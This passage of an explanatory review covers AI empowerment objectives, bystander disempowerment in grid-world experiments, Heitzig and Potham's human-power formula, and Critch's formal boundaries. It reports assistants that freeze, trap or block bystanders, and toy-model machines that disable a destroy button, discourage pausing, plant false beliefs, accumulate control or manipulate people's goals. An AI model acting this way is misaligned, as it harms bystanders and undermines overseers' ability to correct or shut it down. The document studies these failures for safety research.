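where R covers the rest of the difference between the two assistants, including any good the tested one does for the bystander at other moments. Suppose the assistant faces one such choice, at the very start, and takes the trade-off action 90 per cent of the time, while a random assistant would take it 20 per cent of the time. Then η is 0.7. If the action costs the bystander 2 bits, the expected loss is at least 1.4 bits, unless the assistant makes up for some of it later.

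An assistant can meet these conditions without ill will towards anyone, because its reward includes the user's gain but not the bystander's loss. The theorem doesn't establish, however, how often such actions are available in real environments or how large R is.

### Four hundred layouts

To find out how often disempowerment happens, Yang and colleagues built a test suite, Disempower-Grid, and generated 400 layouts. Each is a small grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, and neither can move the boxes. Their rewards are independent, so either can gain without the other losing.

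The weakest assistant moves around the grid and pushes boxes next to it, and the next can also pull them. The third has no body and can shift any box on the grid. The strongest can also freeze the bystander in place for a few steps.

Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to make the user likely to reach their goal, as a goal-inference method would. The second kind could observe that goal, so wrong guesses about it cannot explain the harm they did. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

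| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

At every level of ability, assistants that knew and pursued the user's goal disempowered bystanders more often than the other assistants did, and the gap was widest when assistants could freeze people.

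That gap probably arises because the objectives cover different lengths of time. The user and the bystander cannot walk through each other, so a bystander in a narrow passage can delay the user. An assistant whose goal is for the user to arrive benefits from removing that risk anywhere along the route, and freezing the bystander removes it at once. The estimate of the user's empowerment covers only the next three steps, so a bystander further away does not affect it. An assistant that can move any box also has more ways to free the user without affecting the bystander's route, which may be why the figures in the first column fall.

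These percentages need careful interpretation. The program that generates the layouts encloses the user in a small space with boxes and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. Yang and colleagues also counted drops of any size. Even if an assistant had no real effect on the bystander, random variation between training runs would produce a drop in about half the layouts. The 96 per cent figure is far above that level, but most of the others are near or below it, so they show little without the size of the drops.

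### Four ways to disempower a bystander

Better evidence that the effect is real comes from individual layouts, where one can watch how it happens. Yang and colleagues describe four mechanisms.

If the assistant has a body that nobody can walk through, it can keep a bystander from finishing by standing on the bystander's goal. This can happen because the assistant has no information about where the bystander is heading, and its objective treats all squares out of the user's way as equally good.

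The assistant can also create a bottleneck. In one hand-made layout from the first version of the paper, the user starts in a corner behind the assistant and a box. The assistant pushes the box to the right, which frees the user but blocks the hallway the bystander needs. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back, but it never did, because it got no reward for keeping the hallway open. When Yang and colleagues removed its ability to pull, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

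In the third mechanism, the assistant leaves the bystander trapped. It could move a box to let them out, but its work is over once the user can move freely.

The fourth is freezing the bystander. In the hand-made layout where this was possible, the assistant did it more and more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose too. The assistant learned to do this from a reward based only on the user's empowerment.

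In the first version, Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four objectives in these hand-made layouts: the empowerment estimate, Du and colleagues' variance measure, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice and entropic choice. All four significantly disempowered the bystander in every layout, so the problem is not specific to one objective.

### Counting the bystander too

The obvious repair is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried the plain sum:

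$$\max_{\pi_A}\; \big(J_U(\pi_A) + J_B(\pi_A)\big)$$

J_U is the same total for the user. The joint objective was tested in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less than with the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment.

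The appendix to the first version reverses the split, with 51 layouts where the bystander gained and 55 where they still lost. Either way, the changes were small. The bystander's empowerment ended up 2.08 per cent above its level with a random assistant where they gained, and 0.59 per cent below it elsewhere. The joint objective mostly stopped the assistant from doing harm, and did little to improve the bystander's position.

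The ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts, or 96 per cent. An assistant with the same ability to push and pull disempowered the bystander in only 56 per cent of the generated layouts. The rates differ because Yang and colleagues based all 110 layouts on the hand-made grid with the hallway, keeping the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Only the goal and the key that each person had to collect changed position. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box across.

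This also limits what the joint trial can show. The empowerment estimate does not depend on anyone's goal, so moving the goals changes the assistant's problem only by changing where people walk. This makes the 106 layouts closer to one floor plan tested many times than to 106 separate tests. The user's loss might be smaller in a building with a second way out.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), which Yang and colleagues credit for the joint objective, instead treated the group as a single agent and measured how much its members' combined actions determine what happens next. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a corridor, each with a switch that flips the same light. Together they control the light completely, which is worth 1 bit. But if each presses at random, neither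 alone has any influence over the light, so their separate scores sum to zero. An objective that rewards the group's control can therefore be high even when no individual can rely on getting anything.

The plain sum, like the weighted sums in considerate reinforcement learning, lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham propose a fairer way to combine people's power. An assistant also has to know what each bystander can do to compute their score, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with many bystanders.

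The earlier caregiving abstract announced extensions of empowerment that would let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later trial suggests that, at least in a narrow hallway, protecting a bystander reduces the user's reward. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that is a fault. They suggest that an assistant that accepts this loss may fit society's values better, depending on whose interests it is meant to serve.

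A machine with its own task and no user can be considerate of the people around it while giving up very little. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to cross a space shared with five simulated people. Three quarters of the weight in its reward went to those people's empowerment, and the rest went to reaching its destination safely. The people took an average of 9.1 seconds to reach their destinations, compared with 10.7 seconds around a robot trained by a leading rival method. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them, so its presence hardly slowed them down. The considerate robot took 10.9 seconds to finish its own trip, and the rival took 10.6. When 30 real people each steered one of the simulated pedestrians, they rated the considerate robot as more social.

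### How well does the measure catch the harm?

Using a random assistant as the reference affects what counts as a loss. A random assistant sometimes moves a box out of a trapped person's way by luck, so an assistant that ignores the trapped person can score worse than the reference without doing anything to them. The opposite error can occur when the assistant can freeze people, because the random assistant freezes them too. If the random assistant has ten actions and one of them freezes the bystander for four steps, the bystander spends about a third of the time frozen. An assistant that deliberately froze people just as often would register no loss. Comparing with an assistant that does nothing would avoid both errors.

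The three-step estimate also captures only a small part of a person's control, because it treats every move after the first as random. For example, a bystander on an open floor who can step in four directions or stay put could be on any of 25 squares after three steps. If they move at random, their effective empowerment under the full definition is 4.25 bits, but the estimate gives only 0.71 bits.

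If the assistant leaves a box on the bystander's goal, which is the square next to them, the estimate falls by one fifth, to 0.57 bits, although the bystander has lost the only place they wanted to reach. If the goal is four or more steps away, the estimate does not change. If the assistant is standing on the goal, the drop is smaller than with a box, because the assistant soon wanders off in the simulation. Freezing, by contrast, reduces the estimate to zero at once, because no first step has any effect.

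The measure can therefore miss serious harm, which is one case of the gap that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved between empowerment and the ability to attain goals. It can also indicate harm where there is none, for example when a box closes off a side passage that the bystander would never have used. The independent rewards in Disempower-Grid help because they show whether bystanders reached their goals less often. In the hand-made layouts, the bystanders' rewards fell along with their empowerment.

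The grids are small, and each has only one bystander. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway wide enough for only one person. In a large open room, a bystander would walk round the box. Homes and hospitals have many doorways and lifts, but nobody has measured how often an assistant's work would block them.

The simulated people in the revision use a standard route-planning program to find a short path to their goal. They do not learn the assistant's habits, ask it to move or push a box back. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* instead calculates each agent's empowerment after all the agents have adjusted to one another, so that none could gain by changing its behaviour alone. When two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment in this way, they cooperated if they were about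 equally strong, but otherwise the stronger one dominated. Bystanders who can respond might therefore regain some of what they lose to a weak assistant, but responding may not help them against a much stronger one.

### Intrusion, obstruction or neglect?

Bystander disempowerment puts all four mechanisms on one scale, but an ordinary observer would not judge them alike.

Freezing is the clearest intrusion because it takes away the bystander's control of their own body, while the other mechanisms change the bystander's surroundings. Most people would object to it even if it lasted only a moment and the bystander had planned to stand still anyway.

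The bottleneck case looks more like obstruction. The assistant resembles a driver who parks across the exit of a car park, which is inconsiderate and may cause serious trouble for the people inside, but does not involve touching anyone. Standing on the bystander's goal is also obstruction if the goal is a public bench, but it is an intrusion if the goal is the bystander's own bed. The grid does not represent this difference, because none of its squares belongs to anyone.

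In the generated layouts, the bystander starts with a clear route and only the assistant can move boxes, so if the bystander ends up walled in, the assistant has normally done it. People would call that confinement and judge it much more harshly than neglect, where the assistant finds someone already trapped and leaves them there. The measure gives both cases the same score if the bystander is equally stuck in each and would have been equally free with the reference assistant.

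## Can one objective protect the power of everyone affected?

A machine that maximises the plain sum of people's empowerment can take control away from one person whenever someone else gains more. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that limits such trade-offs. It combines the power of everyone the machine affects, now and in the future, into one number, and the machine favours actions that raise that number. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived most of the formula from axioms, so a reader who dislikes one of its results can trace that result to an assumption.

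The calculation starts with each person's goal-attainment power, I, roughly the logarithm of the number of goals they could reliably reach. Three further steps combine this power across people, over time and across uncertain futures.

### Across people

The power of everyone at one moment is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi\, I_h(s)}$$

The sum runs over all people h, and ξ > 0 sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Each term measures one person's powerlessness. It equals 1 for someone with no choice and shrinks towards zero as their power grows. The minus sign turns the result back into a measure of power.

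Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, which means each can choose among four goals. Both terms are 1/4, so P is 1. If one person has 0 bits and the other has 4, the terms are 1 and 1/16, and P is −0.09. Simply adding the bits would give 4 in both cases.

The most important axiom is limited trade-off, which holds that some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them. Heitzig and Potham also require that the formula ignore people's identities, and that the ranking of situations stay the same if every goal becomes harder to attain by the same factor. These two requirements, together with some technical conditions, leave three possibilities: a person's contribution can grow ever faster with their power, grow in proportion to it, or level off. Only a contribution that levels off fits limited trade-off, because otherwise a large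 enough gain to one person could outweigh any loss to another.

A corollary shows how much protection this gives. Suppose ξ is 2 and four people have one bit each, so each can choose between two goals. A machine could take away one person's choice and raise the other three to x bits each. The sums of the powerlessness terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & 4 \times 2^{-2\times 1} = 1\\
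\text{after:}\quad & 2^{-2\times 0} + 3 \times 2^{-2x} = 1 + 3 \times 2^{-2x}
\end{aligned}$$

The second sum is always greater than 1, so P falls from 0 to below 0 however large x is. Even if the three others could each choose among 1,024 goals, the total would be slightly worse than before. In general, gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each can't offset the loss of a person's last bit.

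With a fourth beneficiary, the protection fails. The sum is 5/4 before and 1 + 4 × 2^(−2x) after, which is lower once x exceeds 2. The objective therefore allows the machine to take one person's last choice if it gives four others more than four options each. The 2025 paper set ξ to 1, which keeps gains to one other person from outweighing that loss, but not gains to two or more.

A designer could raise ξ, but it would have to be about 20 to keep one person's loss from being outweighed by gains to a million others. At that level, the formula depends almost entirely on the power of the least powerful person. Raising that person from 1 bit to 1.1 would count as an improvement even if it cut a million other people from 3 bits to 2.1, which is roughly from eight options to four. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

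They defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights, citing the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. Such a right guarantees each person control over at least something, whatever others would gain by overriding it. The corollary gives a similar guarantee, but only when the others already have a bit each. Suppose ξ is 2, Ann has one bit and Ben has none. If the machine takes Ann's bit and gives Ben two, the sum falls from 1.25 to 1.06, so P rises. A right would normally belong to Ann, but the formula doesn't depend on who holds which bits, so the fact that the choice was hers has no effect on P. The formula also protects an amount of choice rather than any particular choice, so someone left with only a choice between tea and coffee still has one bit.

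Adding a person with any finite amount of power also lowers P, because each person adds a positive term to the sum. When ξ is 1, one person with 2 bits of power gives a P of 2, while two such people give a P of 1. Heitzig and Potham take the list of people as given, and acknowledge that questions about population and who counts as human would arise in very large settings. A machine that could influence births, or its own list of who counts, would score higher with fewer people.

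### Over time and under uncertainty

The next two formulas have the same shape:

$$\begin{aligned}
T &= -\log_2 \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\\
L(s_t) &= -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[\,2^{-\rho T}\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

T scores one possible future, starting at time t. The machine's discount factor γ_r makes later moments count for less, and η sets the size of the penalty for uneven power over time. The machine tries to raise L, which averages over all the futures that might follow, with ρ setting the aversion to uncertainty.

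For time, the main axiom is that adding the same beginning to two futures does not change which ranks higher, which leads to a constant discount factor. For uncertainty, the main axiom comes from the theory of rational choice under risk. It says that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect how they rank, which leads to the average. In both steps, the axioms still allow formulas in which unevenness makes no difference or even raises the result. Heitzig and Potham chose versions in which unevenness lowers the result because they want the machine to keep people's power steady and predictable.

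Suppose η and ρ are 1 and there is no discounting. If P is 2 today and 2 tomorrow, T is 1, but if P is 0 today and 4 tomorrow, T is −0.09. If T is certain to be 2, L is 2, but if T is equally likely to be 0 or 4, L is only 0.91.

Over long periods, this gives much less protection against a brief loss of power, because the sum over time can offset a short, complete loss of control with a small lasting gain. Suppose one person has 2 bits of power at every step, with ξ and η at 1 and γ_r at 0.99. A machine could remove all their power for one step, perhaps by freezing them in place, and still raise T if their power afterwards were 2.05 bits, which is like having 4.1 options instead of 4.

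The designer must also model death and disaster as lasting states, as Heitzig and Potham do in their examples of a coma and a destroyed machine. Each further step adds a positive term to the sum, so a future that stops early can score higher than a good one that continues. In the same example, T is −4.6 if the person keeps 2 bits forever. If they lose everything after one step, T is −0.3 if the model ends there and −6.6 if the powerless state lasts forever.

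The order of the steps also matters. Because the formula combines people before it combines moments, it gives the same score whether two people take turns being powerless or one of them always is. If one person has 0 bits and the other has 4 at every moment, P is the same whichever person has 0. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that scores each person's whole life first and then combines the lives. With ξ at 2, the other parameters at 1 and two moments, this version gives −1.2 if the two people take turns and −2.0 if the same person is powerless both times. They kept the order that combines people first for mostly practical reasons, including that it yields a reward for each moment, from which a machine can learn.

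### Maximising softly

Having scored the possible futures, the machine does not simply take the best action. It picks each action with a probability that depends on its score:

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\,\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}, \qquad Q_r(s,a) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[\,2^{-L(s')}\,\big]$$

Q_r is the long-term power the machine expects after taking action a, and s′ is the state that follows. The parameter β_r sets how strictly the machine maximises. At zero, the machine acts at random, and at infinity, it always takes the action with the highest score. The 2025 experiment set β_r to 5, which makes an action 32 times as likely as one that scores one bit lower.

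Heitzig and Potham want this softness because their formula will "almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, and a machine that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice whatever the formula leaves out. But softness also means the machine sometimes takes actions it rates as harmful. In the example above, permanently removing all the power of the person with 2 bits lowers the score by only 2 bits, so with β_r at 5 the machine is 1,024 times as likely to choose the safe action as the harmful one. If it faced the same choice a thousand times, it would probably take the harmful action at least once. The harmful action is less likely when the person has more power to lose, but its probability is never zero.

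A designer could instead use L as a limit on a machine that has another task. Heitzig and Potham suggest permitting an action only if the long-term power it leads to is at least what it would be if everyone's combined power stayed permanently at its present level. Within that limit, the machine could help its user as usual. This would bring the method closer to an impact measure, since the machine would have to preserve power but not increase it.

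### Four results in toy models

Heitzig and Potham prove four propositions about how a machine with this objective behaves in very simple situations.

One concerns menus. A machine that maximises empowerment would offer a person as many options as it could. Goal-attainment power takes account of mistakes, so beyond some point further options lower it. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is

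$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

Here β_h describes how reliably the person picks what they want, and ζ is the exponent that rewards reliability in goal-attainment power. Someone with a β_h of 3 picks the wrong one of two options about 5 per cent of the time. With ζ at 2, the machine would offer this person 19 options, and they would get the one they wanted only 53 per cent of the time, so the limit on menu length is loose. A larger ζ leads to shorter menus and fewer mistakes.

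Another proposition explains why the machine asks for confirmation. A person wants it to do either A or B, gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and cannot undo the result. If they fail to confirm, the process starts again. Confirmation prevents mistakes but causes delay, which lowers the person's capability through their discount factor of 0.99. Their capability for each goal is 0.89 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one, and 0.958 with two, so the machine asks once and then obeys. The 2025 paper had predicted two confirmations from the same numbers because its formula did not count the delay in the first round.

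The machine also makes binding commitments when it can. In an example from 2025, it can do A or B after the person presses one of two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, so their capability for each goal is 1/2 and their power is −1 bit. If the machine commits to a meaning for each button and the person chooses reliably, their power is close to 1 bit. The general proposition shows that a fully maximising machine does at least as well by committing to what it would have done anyway, provided the person is perfectly rational and trusts the commitment.

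In the last proposition, a person has one button that pauses the machine and another that destroys it, and the machine can disable either. The person can do more with the machine's help than without it, but also gains a little power from being able to pause or destroy it. In most cases the machine leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently.

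The more people rely on the machine, the more reason it has to stop them from pausing it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the person has a power score of 100 with the machine running and 90 without it. The machine allows pausing if it expects to be paused less than about 9 per cent of the time. If the score without it were 50, their formulas would lower that limit to about 1 per cent. With the original scores, if the machine expected to be paused 5 per cent of the time, it would leave the destroy button working only if the chance of someone pressing it were below about one in a thousand at each step.

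Potham and Harms (2025) proposed that a language model should instead aim to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. The model would protect itself only to keep those people in control. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, nobody is designated to be in charge, and switching the machine off is one possible human goal among many.

### The experiment with a key

The 2025 paper also tested the objective in a small grid world. A simulated person was behind a locked door, and their goal was to reach a green square on the other side. The machine was not given this goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would behave for each goal, then learned its own behaviour from a reward based only on the person's power.

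In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the machine fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It received no separate reward for any of these steps, so the result shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions. But Heitzig and Potham did not compare the objective with any other method, and earlier empowerment methods had already produced helpers that opened doors and cleared paths.

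The grid world and the four propositions each include only one person, so the part of the formula that protects one person from gains to others played no role in these results. Only the axioms and the corollary support it. Heitzig and Potham say that tests in large environments with real people are crucially needed. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) maximised only the agent's own empowerment, though in a much larger world, the survival game Crafter, where the agent built a house.

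### Predictions without a general proof

The 2026 paper lists further behaviours that Heitzig and Potham expect but have not proved. Some are welcome. For example, the machine should follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people plan around them. Others are troubling, and the 2025 paper's supplement works through small examples of them.

The machine may raise P by creating false beliefs. Suppose two people each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When each correctly predicts what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects. If the machine instead convinces both that the other will defect, both cooperate, since 1/3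 is better than 1/6. With ξ at 1 and ζ at 2, this deception raises P from −3.3 to −1.8, but the person who would have defected is worse off, with a 3/4 chance of success instead of certainty. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the difference between what people believe about one another and what the machine expects them to do.

The machine may also gain more power than it gives away. In another example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The machine gives the person the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because passing on switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does. If it has to operate the switches it kept before each new box will open, it will also use that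 power.

Power can move between people too. When two people gain power in proportion to the resources they receive, the machine splits the resources equally. Suppose instead that power grows with the square of resources, with one unit to share and ξ at 1. An equal split would give each person a quarter of a bit of power, so the machine gives everything to one of them, who then has a full bit. The aversion to inequality is too weak here to prevent one person from getting all the power.

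In another example, the machine can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill is an extra option, but using it would end nearly all the others. With a power score of 100 and γ_r at 0.99, the machine provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Many people would approve of that result, but the same reasoning applies to any risky choice a person might want to make for themselves.

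Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects are not clearly undesirable, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power as the formula measures it. This is a reasonable answer to someone who accepts the formula but dislikes one of its results. It is less convincing if the formula is in doubt, and Heitzig and Potham's case for soft maximisation depends on the formula being incomplete. They also call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail, including by relying on a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave.

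Changing the model might reduce some of the risks. To discourage the machine from making people dependent on it, Heitzig and Potham suggest having it assume a small chance that it will stop working at any step. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

Steven Byrnes (2026) objects more broadly, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, that empowering people is an unclear aim because a capable machine can change what they want. Nobody has found a principled way to separate good advice from manipulation, and even true information can change a person's goals. Byrnes doubts that any precise definition of empowerment would help with the problem.

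Heitzig and Potham's basic formula avoids part of this difficulty. It counts all possible goals equally, so persuading someone to prefer one goal over another neither raises nor lowers the machine's score. The problem gets worse if a designer weights goals by how likely the person is to hold them. Suppose two of four rooms are locked and a person is equally likely to want any of them. The machine could raise its score by unlocking the doors or by persuading the person to want only the open rooms.

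Heitzig's later work is more cautious about using such measures as objectives. In a November 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, do not claim that goal-attainment power or empowerment is a safe objective by itself. They mention a companion study of how a machine that maximises goal attainment could manipulate the list of goals that determines its score. They also propose that operators monitor how much power users of a deployed system retain, by comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain a goal by chance. They describe the result as a measurement, not a training signal.

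## What does it mean to respect a boundary, and can it be measured?

Empowerment and goal-attainment power depend on what a person can bring about, whereas boundaries, as Critch defines them, depend on the route by which the outside world affects a person. Suppose someone raises a hand when a lamp lights up. They might do so because they see the lamp and decide to respond, or because a stranger has wired it to an electrode on their arm. The hand goes up in both cases, but the electrode bypasses the person's senses and judgement.

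### Four parts of the world

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) treats the world as a Markov chain, meaning its next state depends only on its present one, and divides each state into four parts.

| Part | Symbol | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera, or inside | V | Thoughts, memories, organs |
| Passive boundary, or perceptions | P | Light on the retina, pressure on the skin |
| Active boundary, or actions | A | Speech, movement |
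| Environment | E | Everything else |

The four parts must cover everything in the world without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space. P and A together form the boundary. If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A.

Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives no further information about the other. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because perceptions carry influence inward while actions carry it outward. He defines a living system as a part of the world that has such a boundary, and whose inside and boundary together make decisions that maintain this structure.

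### Infiltration and exfiltration

Two quantities measure the leaks:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Infil}(\phi) &= \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)\\
\text{Exfil}(\phi) &= \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and I is conditional mutual information, which is mutual information for an observer who already knows the variables after the bar. Agg combines the results for all moments into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum.

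An observer knows a person's inside, actions and perceptions at one moment and tries to predict their inside and actions at the next. Infiltration is how much the prediction improves if the observer also learns the state of the environment. It is zero if the environment affects the person only through their perceptions. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction, from the person's inside to the environment. It is above zero if, for example, a scanner reads someone's thoughts before they have said or done anything.

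The lamp example can be modeled with one bit for each part. At every step, a fresh coin toss decides whether the lamp is on or off. The person sees it one step later, has it in mind one step after that, and then raises their hand if it was on. In the breached version, the electrode raises the hand if the lamp was on one step earlier and keeps it down otherwise.

| | Next perception | Next thought | Next action | Infiltration |
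|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | E | P | V | 0 bits |
| Breached | E | P | E | 1 bit |

In the intact case, the next thought copies P and the next action copies V. An observer who knows V, A and P can already predict both, so seeing the lamp adds no information and infiltration is zero. In the breached case, the observer can still predict the thought but has 1 bit of uncertainty about the hand. Seeing the lamp removes that uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 bit. If the electrode works only one time in ten, and the person controls the hand otherwise, infiltration falls to about 0.05 bits.

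The choice of Agg matters for brief intrusions. If the electrode works at only one known step in a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits, but the maximum is still 1 bit. Using the average would therefore give almost no weight to a single stabbing in a long life.

The lamp fully determines the hand's position in the intact case too, three steps later. So infiltration doesn't measure how strongly the world influences a person. A convincing lie passes through the ears, so its infiltration is zero. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) explains Critch's definition in plain language. In the discussion under it, one reader objected that knowing an attacker can only come in through the usual channels doesn't help much, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might be able to do all the damage it wanted by talking.

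### The decision rule

Critch's definition also requires that the living system make decisions. A decision rule, r, takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. It leaves out the environment, so it can be accurate only to the extent that the environment does not interfere directly. Critch measures how well the rule predicts the system's behavior, not how wise that behavior is.

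One of Critch's suggestions for measuring the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, which gives the cost in bits of predicting with the wrong probabilities. The average error at each step is then the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(T \,\|\, r)\big] = I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar{T} \,\|\, r)\big]$$

T stands for the true probabilities given the whole state of the world, and T̄ for the best possible prediction from V, A and P alone. The first part is infiltration at that step, and the second is how much the rule misdescribes the system even without infiltration. Neither part can be negative, so if a rule describes a system perfectly, infiltration is zero, as Critch states.

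The second part is needed because infiltration alone misses some obvious violations. Suppose someone ties the person's hand down for good. The hand now stays down whatever the lamp does, so observing the environment doesn't help predict it, and infiltration is zero. But the person's old rule was to raise the hand after seeing the lamp. If that rule was 99 per cent reliable, its error is now about 3.3 bits per step. The designer has to keep the old rule as the standard, because a new rule of "never raise the hand" would fit the tied-up person perfectly.

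A living system also has to keep its own rule accurate. If the rule fits well over time, the boundary has stayed fairly intact, and the system has done little to make the rule inaccurate, for example by making a fatal choice.

A matching condition applies to the environment. A situation rule takes A, P and E and predicts the next P and E, without using information about the system's interior. It works well when exfiltration is low and the environment does not undermine the rule's future accuracy. Critch calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable" and suggests this as a definition of having a niche. An organism needs both rules to stay reasonably accurate to survive. The full definition therefore covers more than infiltration. For example, destroying all of someone's food would make their surroundings inhospitable, and no rule describing a living person would fit them for long.

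### Consent

Living things often let others in. Critch's example is two paramecia, single-celled organisms that open to each other to exchange DNA. Call them Alex and Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule free to operate, and that rule leads Bailey to open as well, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Infiltration is 1 bit whether or not the person asked for the electrode, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, and by that definition the electrode is a violation even if the person requested it to treat paralysis. To tell the cases apart, an observer would have to look further back and check whether the person's own rule, applied to their own perceptions, produced the action that let the electrode in.

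David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, explained why consent matters in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an exchange with Lakin. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut them open to remove a tumour. A machine that protected every boundary without exception would prevent the operation, and neither patient nor surgeon could override it. Dalrymple believes that the "boundary protocols" Critch ultimately has in mind, which would set out when and how to open up, would solve this problem, but he could not see how to work out the mathematics. Critch describes the paramecia in words and gives no formula for consent.

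Any formula would also have to handle the limits of consent. Suppose the customer in Critch's example has let the electrician in to do repairs. If the electrician then rigs the thermostat to send messages from the customer's email account, Critch considers that a violation even though the thermostat is electrical. But a joke about an overheard phone call does no harm, even though it is outside the scope of the work.

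Consent to a change in one's own preferences is harder still. Critch describes letting someone else change what you want as "a profound kind of vulnerability". People can use Bayes' theorem to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, but they have no comparable rule for revising their preferences. Critch suggests looking for principles about when to let outside influences in by studying embryos, whose cells open and close channels to their neighbours as they build a body.

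### What researchers want from boundaries

Critch suggests that "too much" impact often means violating a boundary. An AI system also needs to know when it has done enough, and Critch thinks "enough" will usually mean enough to keep some living or life-supporting system working, such as enough food for a person or money for a business. In a plan for the company Encultured AI, quoted in Lakin's (2023) *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Critch wrote that researchers could often restate attempts at "minimizing side effects" more specifically as respect for boundaries.

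Some examples fit the definition better than others. One of Critch's cases of too much impact is destroying a beautiful park to build a road. A park supports life but doesn't make decisions in any ordinary sense, so this example relies on the separation of inside from outside and doesn't obviously involve the decision rule.

Corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, can also be expressed in terms of boundaries. Critch describes a corrigible system as one that opens its own boundary so that people can shut it down or rewrite its code. It must also not interfere with their decision about whether to do so, so it can't tamper with their perceptions, actions or thoughts.

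Dalrymple wants to use boundaries more specifically, to formalise injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. A third injunction, against excluding people from cooperation, is a more ambitious aim. All three come from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) proposes that people and AI systems first build a model of the world that people can understand. A separate program then checks every policy against that model before anyone uses the policy. The checker needs a precise list of what to forbid, and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions) is the claim that a good enough list exists. Each item on the list scores a possible future between minus infinity and zero, where zero means no violation. Under the hypothesis, humanity very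 probably survives if every score is close to zero, and it is feasible to keep them all there with technology within reach of present science.

The list therefore has to guarantee much less than everything people care about. Dalrymple hoped that some natural property lies between "all the principles humanity would endorse on reflection" and "don't kill everyone", and that respect for boundaries might be it. During an initial period, while the system builds large-scale infrastructure, the plan scores only the difference that the system's own actions make. Scoring that difference requires choosing a baseline, which is also a problem for impact measures. In 2024, Dalrymple added a note that a later programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely superseded the draft.

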